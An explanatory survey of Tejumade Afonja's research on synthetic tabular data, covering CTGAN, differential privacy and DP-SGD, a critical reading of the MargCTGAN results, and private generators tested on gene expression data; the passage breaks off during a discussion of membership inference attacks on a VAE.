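# Tejumade Afonja's research on private synthetic tabular data

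## Synthetic tables, CTGAN and differential privacy before 2023

Tejumade Afonja is a doctoral researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. In AIhub's interview *DataLike* (2024), she said she works on privacy-preserving generative models for tables and on speech models for African-accented English. CISPA's page *Tejumade Afonja* lists three of her papers on generating tables: MargCTGAN, which adapts a standard model to small datasets; a study of gene expression data; and DP-2Stage, which trains language models to generate tables.

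Synthetic tabular data consists of artificial rows generated by a model fitted to a real table. The rows should resemble the real records without copying them. In *Synthetic Tabular Data*, Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) give a hospital's patient diagnoses and a shop's customer purchases as typical cases of tables that would be useful to analysts who are not allowed to see them. They point to privacy law and to the promises that organisations make to the people in their files. A synthetic table with the same columns and similar statistics would let an outsider test a hypothesis or train a predictor without access to the original. Statistical offices are also interested in synthetic data, and *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) cites public releases of census data alongside uses in finance and health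 care. The approach does not suit every table. Cormode and colleagues note that when there are only a few cases of a rare disease, changing any detail may hide the pattern that a researcher is looking for.

### Why an artificial row can still leak

Park, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), in *Data Synthesis based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that no synthetic record corresponds to any particular real one, and wrongly concluded that re-identification is therefore impossible. A model that has memorised some of its training rows can produce near-copies of them, even without a formal link between the real and synthetic tables. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the belief that synthetic data is inherently private among the field's dangerous misconceptions. Synthetic data can also leak information without copying any rows. If the highest income in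 the synthetic table rises whenever one very rich person is in the real table, the synthetic table reveals that person's presence.

Park and colleagues did recognise this last danger, membership inference, in which someone who already holds a record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. If the table covers the patients of a cancer clinic, learning that a person's record was included effectively reveals their diagnosis. Researchers usually test the attack by training many generators with the record and many without it, then checking how well a classifier can separate the resulting synthetic tables. An area under the curve of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

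### Generative adversarial networks and CTGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an artificial row. The discriminator D takes a row and outputs the probability that it is real. Park and colleagues give the standard objective, in which x is a real row and E an average:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

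Training alternates between the two networks. A discriminator step takes a batch of real rows and a batch of generated rows and changes D's weights to move its outputs for the two batches apart. A generator step then changes G's weights so that D's outputs for the generated rows move towards "real". The generator never receives a real row and learns about the data only through the discriminator. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of row.

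GANs had their early successes with images, but tables pose different problems. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, examined eight real datasets and found that 57 of 123 continuous columns had more than one peak. In 636 of 1,048 categorical columns, a single category filled over 90% of the rows. They designed CTGAN for such tables. It uses a GAN objective based on the Wasserstein distance, in which the discriminator outputs an unrestricted score and a penalty keeps the length of its gradient close to 1. It also adapts the GAN to tables in three ways.

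CTGAN uses *mode-specific normalization* for numerical columns because rescaling a column to a fixed range works badly when its values cluster around several peaks. It fits a mixture of bell curves to each column, then picks one curve for each value at random, weighted by how likely each curve is to have produced that value. It records which curve it picked and the value's position relative to that curve's centre, calculated as (c − η)/(4φ), where c is the value, η the centre and φ the standard deviation. For example, if hospital stays cluster around 3 days and around 30 days, and the longer cluster has a standard deviation of 5 days, a stay of 35 days becomes "second curve, position 0.25".

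CTGAN represents each value in a categorical column as a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 in the place of the category and 0 everywhere else. An ordinary softmax output layer would produce fractions such as 0.7 and 0.3, and a discriminator could separate real from generated rows just by checking for fractions. CTGAN therefore uses the *Gumbel-softmax* function, which adds random noise and sharpens the result, so that the output is close to a one-hot vector but still differentiable, as gradient-based training requires.

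CTGAN uses *training-by-sampling* to handle rare categories. At each training step, it picks a categorical column at random, then picks one of its categories with probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's frequency. It gives this choice to the generator as a condition, penalises generated rows that do not meet it, and compares the generated rows with real rows that do. In a column with 9,900 "no" and 100 "yes" entries, plain sampling would draw "yes" 1% of the time, while the logarithmic rule draws it about a third of the time. When the trained model produces a table, drawing the conditions at their original frequencies restores the real proportions.

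Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured the effect on predictors trained on the synthetic rows. Performance fell by 25.7 points when simple rescaling replaced mode-specific normalization, by 17.8 without training-by-sampling, and by 36.5 when they also removed the condition. On the classification datasets, predictors trained on rows from the full CTGAN model reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.469, compared with 0.743 for predictors trained on real rows.

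The same paper introduced TVAE, which scored higher, at 0.519. TVAE is a variational autoencoder in which one network compresses each real row into a short code, another rebuilds the row from the code, and a reconstruction loss penalises differences between the original and rebuilt rows. Park and colleagues' TableGAN scored 0.162 in this comparison. It adds a loss that penalises differences between real and synthetic rows in the means and standard deviations of the features the discriminator computes. MargCTGAN later adapted this idea.

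### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

None of these three designs comes with a proven limit on what its output reveals about one person. Differential privacy (DP) is such a limit. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a table and returns something, for instance a trained generator or a synthetic table. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two tables X and X′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

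Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Leaving δ aside, an outcome with a 1% probability without a patient's record can have a probability of at most 2.7% with it. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether the patient is in the table can therefore reach odds of at most 2.7 to 1, or 73% confidence. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the worst-case bound excludes very little. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless call values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. δ allows a small chance of exceeding the limit, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

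The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which in most work on tables is a row. A patient with two rows gets weaker protection than a patient with one, because the effective ε roughly doubles.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed how to train neural networks under such a guarantee at a moderate budget. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly takes a random batch of records, computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights a small step against it. Their version, DP-SGD, runs as follows:

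1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N records with probability L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients: shrink any that is longer than a threshold C to length C, and leave the others alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
5. Move the weights against this noisy average.
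6. Keep a running account of the privacy cost over all steps.

Clipping limits the effect of any one record on a training step, and the noise is large enough to mask an effect of that size. The method used to add up privacy loss across steps also matters in practice. For 10,000 steps, with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the method of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general theorem available at the time gave 9.34 for the same training run.

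Using a model after it has been trained with differential privacy causes no further privacy loss. By the post-processing theorem, as stated in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks with Model Inversion* (2022), if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then applying any mapping f to M's output is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. For a fixed f, this is because f(M(X)) falls in a set T exactly when M(X) falls in the set of outputs that f sends to T, and the definition already covers that set. The only requirement is that f not use the real table again. The owner of a private generator can therefore draw as many synthetic rows from it as they like.

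### Protecting only the discriminator

*Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (2018) explains how the post-processing theorem gives GANs an advantage. Real rows enter a GAN only through the discriminator. If the discriminator is trained with DP-SGD, its weights are private, and every generator update is computed from those weights and random numbers. The generator therefore inherits the discriminator's guarantee without any added noise of its own. Xu and colleagues mentioned this as a reason not to abandon GANs for TVAE, whose two networks both learn from real rows and so both need protection. Researchers at CISPA had also worked on private GANs. Two of them, Dingfan Chen and Mario Fritz, wrote *GS-WGAN* (2020) with Orekondy and later wrote MargCTGAN with Afonja.

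Adding noise only to the discriminator's training weakens the discriminator while the generator trains as before, which upsets the balance between them. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, generated images of handwritten digits at ε = 10 and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy on real test images rose from 40.3% with one discriminator step per generator step to 93.0% with fifty. The privacy guarantee stayed the same because the number of noisy steps on real data did not change. They tested only images, so the size of the gain may not carry over to tables.

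The argument also assumes that only the discriminator uses the real data, which is false for CTGAN. Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) identified where CTGAN uses real data in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*. The bell curves in mode-specific normalization and the category frequencies behind the conditions both come from the real columns. Rows with rare values enter training more often than others, which makes the privacy accounting inaccurate, and the gradient penalty mixes information from several real rows. Adding noise to the discriminator without changing the rest of CTGAN therefore produces a model that does not satisfy its stated ε.

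Zuo and colleagues closed these gaps, for example by dividing each numerical column into equal bins between limits they assumed to be public. On the Adult census dataset, a score for how well single columns match their real counterparts fell from 0.855 for ordinary CTGAN to 0.759 for the repaired version without noise, and to 0.710 at ε = 1. The redesign seems to have lowered the score more than the noise did, at least on this dataset.

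Ganev and colleagues showed that a careless preprocessing step can leak private information even when the generator has a DP guarantee. They tested two generators built on noisy marginals (a marginal is the distribution of one column, or of a few columns together), both with DP guarantees at ε = 1, on a table of wines in which one record had values far above all the rest. When the software read each column's range directly from the data, a membership inference attack on that record was almost always right. When the range came from outside the data, or from a differentially private estimate, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one configuration. The record was a deliberate worst case, and the same attack stayed close to chance against an unusual record within the range of the others. But a DP guarantee must hold even in the worst case, so the full procedure did not satisfy it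 when the ranges were read directly from the data.

### Four measures of a synthetic table

Researchers judge synthetic tables on utility and fidelity as well as privacy, because a table of pure noise would be perfectly private but useless. Utility is how well the synthetic rows serve a task, and fidelity is how closely their statistics match those of the real rows.

*Machine learning efficacy* measures utility by training a predictor on synthetic rows and testing it on real rows that the generator never received. In *MargCTGAN*, Afonja, Chen and Fritz (2023) used logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks as predictors. Du and Li (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*, object that different predictors can lead to different conclusions about the same generators.

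*Histogram intersection* measures how far a column's real and synthetic distributions overlap. It is the sum, over all categories or numerical bins, of the smaller of the two shares. If a yes/no column is split 60/40 in the real table and 70/30 in the synthetic one, the smaller shares are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so the intersection is 0.9. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Each column is scored separately, so shuffling every column of a real table independently would leave all its scores at 1 while destroying every relationship between the columns.

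*Association difference* captures some of what this misses. It compares the strength of the relationship between each pair of columns in the two tables and averages the absolute gaps, so 0 is a perfect match. If age and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.8 in the real table and 0.5 in the synthetic one, that pair adds a gap of 0.3 to the average. Afonja and colleagues used the Pearson correlation for two numerical columns, Cramér's V for two categorical ones and the correlation ratio for mixed pairs. Du and Li point out that a pair of columns can have the same correlation in both tables and still be distributed very differently.

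*Distance to closest record* is the average distance from a synthetic row to its nearest real row, and it is the hardest of the four to interpret. A large distance suggests unrealistic rows, while a very small one may indicate copying. Afonja and colleagues measured it against 5,000 real test rows, not the training rows, so a generator that reproduced its training table would score about the same as fresh real data. The measure also does not guarantee privacy, as Du and Li stress, because it averages over people. An exact copy of one patient's record among 20,000 synthetic rows would barely change the mean.

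## MargCTGAN and small datasets, 2023

Many sensitive tables are small. A hospital's rare-disease registry may hold a few hundred patients, while researchers usually test generators on tables with tens of thousands of rows. Afonja and colleagues found that CTGAN loses much of its usefulness on small tables, and they designed MargCTGAN to correct this. MargCTGAN keeps CTGAN's two networks, column encoding and training-by-sampling. It changes only the generator's loss, adding a term that compares the averages and spreads of generated rows with those of real rows.

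### The added loss

MargCTGAN compares real and synthetic data along a new set of perpendicular axes, found by principal component analysis (PCA), rather than column by column. The first axis follows the direction in which the real rows vary most, the second follows the direction of the greatest remaining variation, and so on. The real data has no correlations along these axes. Analysts often drop the later axes to shrink a table, but Afonja and colleagues keep them all, so the transformation only rotates the data.

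Let f be this transformation, x a real row in encoded form, G(z) a generated row, E an average and SD a standard deviation. The new loss is:

L_mean = ‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖

L_std = ‖SD[f(x)] − SD[f(G(z))]‖

L_marg = L_mean + L_std

The double bars denote a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The generator minimises the equally weighted sum of L_marg, CTGAN's adversarial loss and CTGAN's penalty for not producing the requested category.

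Suppose a table has two columns, age and blood pressure, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. A poor generator reproduces each column perfectly but makes the two independent. A loss comparing the means and standard deviations of the raw columns would be zero. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the columns, each divided by √2. In the real data, their variances are 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so their standard deviations are 1.34 and 0.45. In the generated data, both standard deviations are 1. L_mean is therefore zero, but L_std is √(0.34² + 0.55²), or about 0.65. The generator can lower this loss by making the two columns rise and fall together.

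PCA does not change L_mean as long as all the components are available, because a rotation does not change the length of a vector. Any benefit from PCA must therefore come from L_std. This term constrains the spread along each component, but not the correlations between the generated components or the shape of each distribution, so the discriminator still has to correct both kinds of error. In the example, generated columns with standard deviations of 1.14 and 0.84 and a correlation of 0.84 would also have a loss of zero.

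### Usefulness from 40 rows to the full table

Afonja and colleagues tested four generators on four datasets. Adult and Census contain US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. News describes articles from the website Mashable, and the task is to predict which became popular. Texas contains hospital discharges, and the task is to predict whether a patient's mortality risk was minor or major. The datasets have 15 to 60 columns. The researchers drew training sets that doubled in size from 40 to 20,480 rows, and also used each full training set, which ranged from about 32,000 to 200,000 rows. They trained every generator for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with three random seeds, and generated five synthetic tables of 20,000 rows from each trained model.

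They computed nine measures and kept one for each aspect of quality, since measures of the same aspect largely agreed. Their tables give relative errors, meaning the gap between the score of the synthetic rows and the score of the real training rows, as a percentage of the latter. For machine learning efficacy, averaged over the four datasets, the errors at a selection of sizes were as follows (lower is better):

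| Training rows | CTGAN | MargCTGAN | TVAE | TableGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 15.07 | 13.14 | 11.03 | 32.24 |
| 5,120 | 35.55 | 21.05 | 16.50 | 23.13 |
| 1,280 | 59.07 | 31.72 | 23.54 | 29.90 |
| 640 | 57.35 | 38.36 | 34.96 | 42.05 |
| 160 | 52.57 | 32.13 | 31.65 | 34.19 |
| 80 | 52.38 | 31.55 | 26.08 | 26.03 |
| 40 | 47.66 | 26.57 | 25.40 | 26.21 |

MargCTGAN had a lower error than CTGAN at all eleven sizes. The difference was about 2 points on the full training sets and 27 points at 1,280 rows, so the new loss helped most when data was scarce. But TVAE had a lower error than both at every size, and the older TableGAN also beat MargCTGAN at 2,560, 1,280, 80 and 40 rows. On this evidence, MargCTGAN clearly improves on CTGAN but is not the best choice for small tables if usefulness is all that matters.

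The errors fall again below 640 rows, but the standard of comparison drops too, because predictors trained on 40 real rows are also poor. The lower errors therefore do not show that the synthetic tables got better. The number of epochs was fixed, so smaller tables also led to fewer weight updates, and the small-data results mix the effects of scarce data and shorter training. When Afonja and colleagues repeated the Adult experiment with 1,000 epochs, MargCTGAN still outperformed CTGAN.

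TVAE's advantage may come with weaker privacy. With 1,280 training rows, its synthetic rows were on average 8.9% closer to real test rows than the real training rows were. Afonja and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of memorisation and pointed to TVAE's reconstruction loss as a cause. But a generator that mostly produces typical rows near the centre of the data would also score as unusually close, so this measure alone cannot establish memorisation. In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) found that a distance-based membership attack was only slightly more successful against TVAE than against CTGAN, with average areas under the curve of 0.530 and 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing.

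### How consistent the improvement is

Afonja and colleagues describe a consistent improvement in both utility and statistical properties. Their own tables support the first half of this claim when the comparison is with CTGAN, but only part of the second. These are the relative errors for the two statistical measures, histogram intersection and association difference:

| Training rows | Histogram, CTGAN | Histogram, MargCTGAN | Association, CTGAN | Association, MargCTGAN |
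|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 8.83 | 6.90 | −278.87 | −328.64 |
| 5,120 | 12.67 | 6.82 | −311.11 | −340.73 |
| 2,560 | 13.85 | 6.93 | −241.34 | −251.48 |
| 1,280 | 14.13 | 6.63 | −221.51 | −174.78 |
| 640 | 13.83 | 6.82 | −133.71 | −108.87 |
| 80 | 11.89 | 9.13 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| 40 | 10.38 | 10.94 | 25.52 | 12.69 |

MargCTGAN had the lowest histogram intersection error of the four generators at every size except 40 rows. It improved on CTGAN in numerical columns, where CTGAN is weak, and the two were about equal in categorical columns. TVAE produced good numerical columns and poor categorical ones, yet predictors trained on its rows performed best. Afonja and colleagues concluded that a table can be useful even when some of its columns have the wrong distribution.

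Afonja and colleagues captioned the association figures "the lower the better", which is true of association difference itself but not of these signed errors. The errors appear to be percentages calculated as (real − synthetic) / real. A value of −278.87 then means that the synthetic table's association difference was nearly 3.8 times that of the real training rows, while +25.52 means that it was about a quarter smaller. On this reading, higher values are better. The paper's text supports this, since Afonja and colleagues name TableGAN as the worst generator on this measure in small samples, and TableGAN has the lowest values there.

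On this reading, MargCTGAN preserved the relationships between columns better than CTGAN from 80 to 1,280 rows, but worse at 40 rows and at every size from 2,560 up. From 5,120 rows up, it was the worst of the four generators. This is an awkward result for a loss that is supposed to carry information about correlations. The large percentages partly reflect a small denominator, since a large real training set has almost the same correlations as the test set. But the denominator is the same for both generators, so it cannot explain why MargCTGAN did worse than CTGAN.

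Afonja and colleagues discuss the failure at 40 rows but do not explain the deficit on larger tables. PCA cannot find more components than there are rows, and Census and News have 41 and 60 columns even before one-hot encoding adds more. With 40 rows, the loss therefore does not penalize the generator for drifting in directions in which those rows do not vary. The deficit on larger tables may come from the gap in L_std described above, which leaves correlations between the generated components unchecked. It may also arise because the loss works on encoded columns, while the evaluation uses Cramér's V and the correlation ratio for categorical columns.

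To test whether PCA was needed, Afonja and colleagues also trained a version that matches means and standard deviations on the raw encoded columns. This version generally did better than plain CTGAN, and MargCTGAN generally did better than both. Matching simple statistics therefore accounts for some of the gain, and PCA for the rest. The order can change when there are fewer rows than features, and they suggest the raw version as a possible alternative then.

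The tables contain averages without a measure of spread, so a small gap, such as the 0.56 points between the two generators on histogram intersection at 40 rows, may be noise. In Shrivastava's experiments, the gap between the best two generators was smaller than the variation between random seeds in 81% of the combinations of dataset and size.

### Distance to closest record as privacy evidence

Afonja and colleagues give no differential privacy guarantee for MargCTGAN. They did not run a membership inference attack on it or compare it with any differentially private generator, such as DP-CTGAN, a version of CTGAN trained with DP-SGD. Afonja's two later papers compare private generators but do not include MargCTGAN. The only evidence of privacy is distance to closest record. On this measure, MargCTGAN's rows were closer to real test rows than CTGAN's but further away than TVAE's. Afonja and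 colleagues called this "an appropriate balance between alignment and privacy protection".

Later work gives strong reasons not to rely on this measure. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) examined a test that companies use to declare synthetic data private. A table passes if, at the 5th percentile of distances, its rows are no closer to the training rows than held-out real rows are. They applied the test to three generators, including CTGAN, on three datasets, and attacked 100 unusual records in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations every synthetic table passed, yet the attacks succeeded against many records, in some cases with an area under the curve above 0.8.

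The most exposed record belonged to the only person in Adult whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN was trained on Adult, which is also one of the datasets in the MargCTGAN paper, that value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables if the person was in the training data and in none if they were not. Anyone who knew of this person could check for the value and learn whether their record was used. Distance measures miss the leak because a synthetic row can have the rare country and differ from the real person in everything else. MargCTGAN uses the same encoding as CTGAN, so it probably has the same weakness, although Afonja and colleagues did not test for it.

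For these results, Yao and colleagues chose records they expected to be vulnerable. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) advise against this practice in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* and recommend measuring risk over all records. However, Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 training records for one generator, a Bayesian network fitted to Adult. The area under the curve was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, even though every synthetic table passed the distance test. The average distance was also unrelated to how well the attacks worked.

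Pilgram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by consulting experts. In 2024, thirteen privacy specialists anonymously scored a list of statements over three rounds and agreed that nobody should use similarity measures alone to report the privacy of synthetic data. One reason they gave was that similarity can also overstate the risk, since a synthetic row that resembles a very common kind of patient does not expose anyone in particular.

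Some researchers still defend distance-based privacy measures on practical grounds. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week and cannot train many extra generators before each release. Its method uses distances inside a membership attack rather than reporting an average distance as a privacy score. *CoRTeC* (2026) compares distances to training rows with distances to an equal number of held-out rows, and also runs four membership attacks. MargCTGAN's evaluation includes neither the comparison with training rows nor the attacks.

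### Why a private discriminator would not be enough

The usual way to make a GAN differentially private would not work for MargCTGAN. This is an inference from MargCTGAN's loss function, as Afonja and colleagues do not discuss the question. *Preserving logical and functional dependencies in synthetic tabular data* (2024) describes how CTAB-GAN+, a relative of CTGAN, applies DP-SGD to its single discriminator. This works only if the generator learns about the real rows solely through the discriminator. In MargCTGAN, the generator also learns directly from the principal components, means and standard deviations of the real data, through L_marg. Its weights would therefore depend on unprotected information, however much noise was added to the discriminator's training.

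A private version could add noise to these statistics, using part of the privacy budget. If it did this once, before training, the generator could reuse the noisy statistics without using more of the budget, by the post-processing theorem. However, one person has more influence on the statistics of a small table. Replacing one row can shift the mean of a column with values between 0 and 1 by up to 1/40 in a table of 40 rows, but by only 1/20,480 in a table of 20,480. The noise needed to hide that shift would be largest on the small tables for which Afonja and colleagues designed MargCTGAN. A private version would also have to close the other gaps that Zuo and colleagues found in CTGAN.

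### Reception and later generators for small tables

Afonja and colleagues presented MargCTGAN as a poster at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2023 and published it that September at the German pattern recognition conference GCPR in Heidelberg. The paper seems to have had little influence since. Shulakov (2024), in *High-Quality Tabular Data Generation using Post-Selected VAE*, mentions it in one sentence as an improved CTGAN for small samples but leaves it out of the experiments. No independent test of MargCTGAN seems to have appeared.

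Shrivastava's benchmark does not include MargCTGAN either, but it tests the setting MargCTGAN was built for. It covers seven generators on eight datasets cut to between 200 and 20,000 rows, and confirms that CTGAN is weak and TVAE strong when data is scarce. With 200 rows of Adult, predictors trained on CTGAN's output had an average area under the curve of 0.536, compared with 0.819 for TVAE. CTGAN may have been at a disadvantage at this size, because on six of the eight datasets tuning selected a batch size larger than the training set.

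SMOTE, a 2002 method that creates new rows by interpolating between neighbouring real ones, scored 0.822 in the same test and runs in a fraction of a second. With one exception, no neural generator beat the best simple method by more than the variation between seeds on any dataset at any size. Afonja and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it is unclear whether MargCTGAN would have beaten it. However, SMOTE's rows stay very close to real ones, and the membership attack reached 0.740 against it, which is a serious drawback when the synthetic data is meant to protect privacy.

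Shrivastava also ran the generators on four clinical datasets that were small to begin with. The generators' rankings agreed only moderately with their rankings on large datasets cut down to a similar size. Afonja and colleagues made all their small tables by cutting down large ones, so their results may not transfer to a real registry of 200 patients.

Newer generators for small tables mostly use other designs. Li, Gan and Qi (2026), in *Towards Synthesizing High-Dimensional Tabular Data with Limited Samples*, introduced CtrTab for tables with hundreds of columns and a few thousand rows. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from corrupted rows and generates new ones from pure noise. Li and colleagues first train an ordinary diffusion model and freeze it. They then train a second network that receives a slightly perturbed copy of each real row and guides the first. They show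 mathematically that the perturbation reduces the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, which helps prevent overfitting.

On five classification datasets, predictors trained on CtrTab's rows came within 0.32% on average of the score of predictors trained on real data. The gap was 0.98% for SMOTE, 5.97% for TabSyn (the diffusion model CtrTab builds on), and 50.09% for CTGAN. Li and colleagues report a gain of "over 90%", which is the reduction in this gap relative to TabSyn, not a rise in accuracy. They did not test MargCTGAN, and they explicitly set privacy aside. CtrTab adds random noise to improve the fit, and this noise provides no differential privacy.

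*TabGift* (2026) addresses data scarcity by training one model on other tables, first on about 2.5 million artificial tables of 128 to 2,048 rows each and then on samples from 72 real datasets. This teaches the model how columns generally tend to relate, whereas MargCTGAN has to learn everything from the few rows it receives.

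## Private generators tested on gene expression data, 2024 to 2026

Afonja's next study tested generators that do have a differential privacy guarantee. In *Towards Biologically Plausible and Private Gene Expression Data Generation*, Chen, Oestreich and colleagues (2024) trained five of them on gene expression data from patients with leukaemia and other conditions. Chen, Oestreich and Afonja share first authorship.

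A gene holds the instructions for a protein. To make the protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, and more copies allow it to make more protein. Gene expression data records the number of copies. In a *bulk* dataset, each row is a sample of many cells, each column is a gene, and each entry is the gene's average activity across those cells. Disease changes which genes are active, so these tables help researchers diagnose patients and develop drugs, but an insurer could also use them to raise a patient's premium.

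The table in this study has 1,181 samples in five classes. Of these, 508 are acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) samples and 634 are labelled "Other", which come from healthy people and patients with other diseases. The remaining three classes, all leukaemias, have only 12, 13 and 14 samples. The original data covers more than 12,000 genes. Chen and colleagues kept 958 "landmark" genes, from which biologists can infer the activity of about 20,000 others.

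Even the reduced table is difficult for DP. Each patient's record affects the statistics of all 958 genes, so there must be enough noise to mask their combined change. With so few patients, the patterns that need to be preserved are also weak and easily lost in that noise.

### How the five generators work

The VAE works like TVAE but also takes the disease class as an input, and its encoder and decoder are both trained with DP-SGD. The GAN uses the Wasserstein objective and applies DP-SGD only to the discriminator.

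RON-Gauss fits a separate bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class. It scales every row to length 1, subtracts a noisy class mean, and projects the rows onto a smaller number of random perpendicular directions. Data projected this way tends to look Gaussian. RON-Gauss then computes a noisy covariance matrix, draws new points from the corresponding Gaussian, and maps them back to the original genes.

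Private-PGM and PrivSyn add noise to marginals instead of gradients. In this study, Private-PGM works as follows:

1. Sort each gene's values into four bins, divided at the quartiles.
2. Count the patients in each bin of each gene, in each class, and in each combination of bin and class.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every count.
4. Find the distribution that minimises ‖v − m‖, where m is the list of noisy counts and v the list of counts the distribution implies.
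5. Draw synthetic patients from that distribution and replace each bin with the mean of the real values in it.

Step 4 reconciles counts that the noise has made inconsistent. For example, the four bins of one gene may add up to 1,170 patients and those of another to 1,195.

The 958 genes and the class label produce 1,917 tables of counts, and each patient adds 1 to one cell in every table. If the noise is spread evenly, hiding one patient at δ = 10⁻⁵ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 22 patients per count at ε = 10 and 39 at ε = 5, even with the tightest privacy accounting. A strong pattern among the AML patients can survive this because they average 127 per bin, but the noise is much larger than the counts for a class of 12 patients, which average three per bin.

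PrivSyn starts from a random table and repeatedly changes its rows until they match the noisy counts. Before this, it normally chooses the most informative pairs of columns to measure. Because 958 genes form 458,403 pairs, Chen and colleagues skipped that step and gave PrivSyn the same gene-by-class counts as Private-PGM.

Neither method therefore measured how any two genes vary together. Private-PGM fits a distribution to these counts in which genes are independent of each other within a class, so two genes can be correlated in its output only if both differ between classes. This limit comes from the choice of marginals, so it would remain even without the noise.

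### High accuracy from unrealistic data

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each synthetic table to predict the disease class and tested it on held-out real patients. Without DP, accuracy was between 86% and 98% for every generator except the GAN. With DP, classifiers trained on data from Private-PGM, PrivSyn and RON-Gauss scored within 7.4% of one trained on real data at ε = 5, and within 5.8% at ε = 100. The GAN did worse and varied more between runs.

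High accuracy is easy to achieve on this dataset because AML and "Other" make up 97% of the samples. A classifier that never recognised the three rare leukaemias could still be right 97% of the time.

The results were much worse on the statistical measures. Without DP, the VAE's histogram intersection was about 0.8, or 6.8% below the reference for real data, while the GAN's was 48.8% below it. Private-PGM and PrivSyn also scored poorly, probably because they output only four distinct values per gene. Distance to closest record did not rise steadily as ε fell, which is further evidence against using it to measure privacy.

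### Differential expression and co-expression

A gene is *differentially expressed* between two diseases if its activity is significantly higher or lower in one than in the other. Chen and colleagues looked for such genes in every pair of classes using a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks and assumes no particular distribution. The true positive rate is the share of the real table's differentially expressed genes that are also differentially expressed in the synthetic table. The false positive rate is the share of the other genes that are differentially expressed in the synthetic table.

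Two genes are *co-expressed* if their activity rises and falls together across samples, as measured by the Pearson correlation r. Groups of co-expressed genes, called modules, often carry out a shared task such as fighting an infection. Chen and colleagues found the modules in the real data and checked whether each was active in the same diseases in the synthetic data.

| Generator with DP | True positive rate | False positive rate | Module activity |
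|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | About 50% at ε = 100, lower at smaller ε | Slightly higher than without DP | Kept for three classes at ε = 50 and 100, then fades |
| GAN | Below 20% | About 10% | Lost |
| RON-Gauss | About 30% | Approaches the true positive rate as ε falls | Lost |
| Private-PGM | Highest of the five at ε ≤ 50 | Rises to about 35% | Kept at ε = 50 and 100, then only in large classes |
| PrivSyn | Below VAE and Private-PGM at ε ≤ 50 | Rises as ε falls | Starts to fade at ε = 50 |

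Without differential privacy, PrivSyn recovered nearly all the differentially expressed genes, and the VAE recovered about 75%. Private-PGM did worse than both. It used the same counts as PrivSyn, so the difference between those two must come from how they turn counts into rows.

Private-PGM's true positive rate rose slightly as the privacy budget shrank, but this probably wasn't an improvement, because its false positive rate rose sharply at the same time. Noise in the gene-by-class counts creates random differences between classes, and some of these will match real ones by chance. Chen and colleagues likewise suspected that the model was producing more differentially expressed genes that were not biologically correct.

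Strong correlations were even harder to reproduce. Biologists usually look for r above 0.7. With DP, only the VAE produced any correlations that strong, and most of them did not exist in the real data. Private-PGM and PrivSyn recovered about half of all positive correlations, with or without noise, as expected from methods that never measure pairs of genes.

Chen and colleagues concluded that no DP method produced biologically plausible data. Their results support this for budgets of 20 and below, but at 50 and 100 the VAE and Private-PGM kept some of the module structure. The rare classes partly explain why the biological results differ from the accuracy results. They hardly affect accuracy, but nine of the ten class pairs in the differential expression test include at least one of them. The gap might be smaller on a dataset with more balanced classes.

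### Attacks on the VAE, and the meaning of ε = 100

Chen and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on the VAE, which they considered the best generator overall. Without DP, an attacker with access to the trained model reached an area under the curve of 0.949, and one with only the synthetic data reached 0.614. Training with DP at ε = 100 reduced both to about 0.52, close to guessing.

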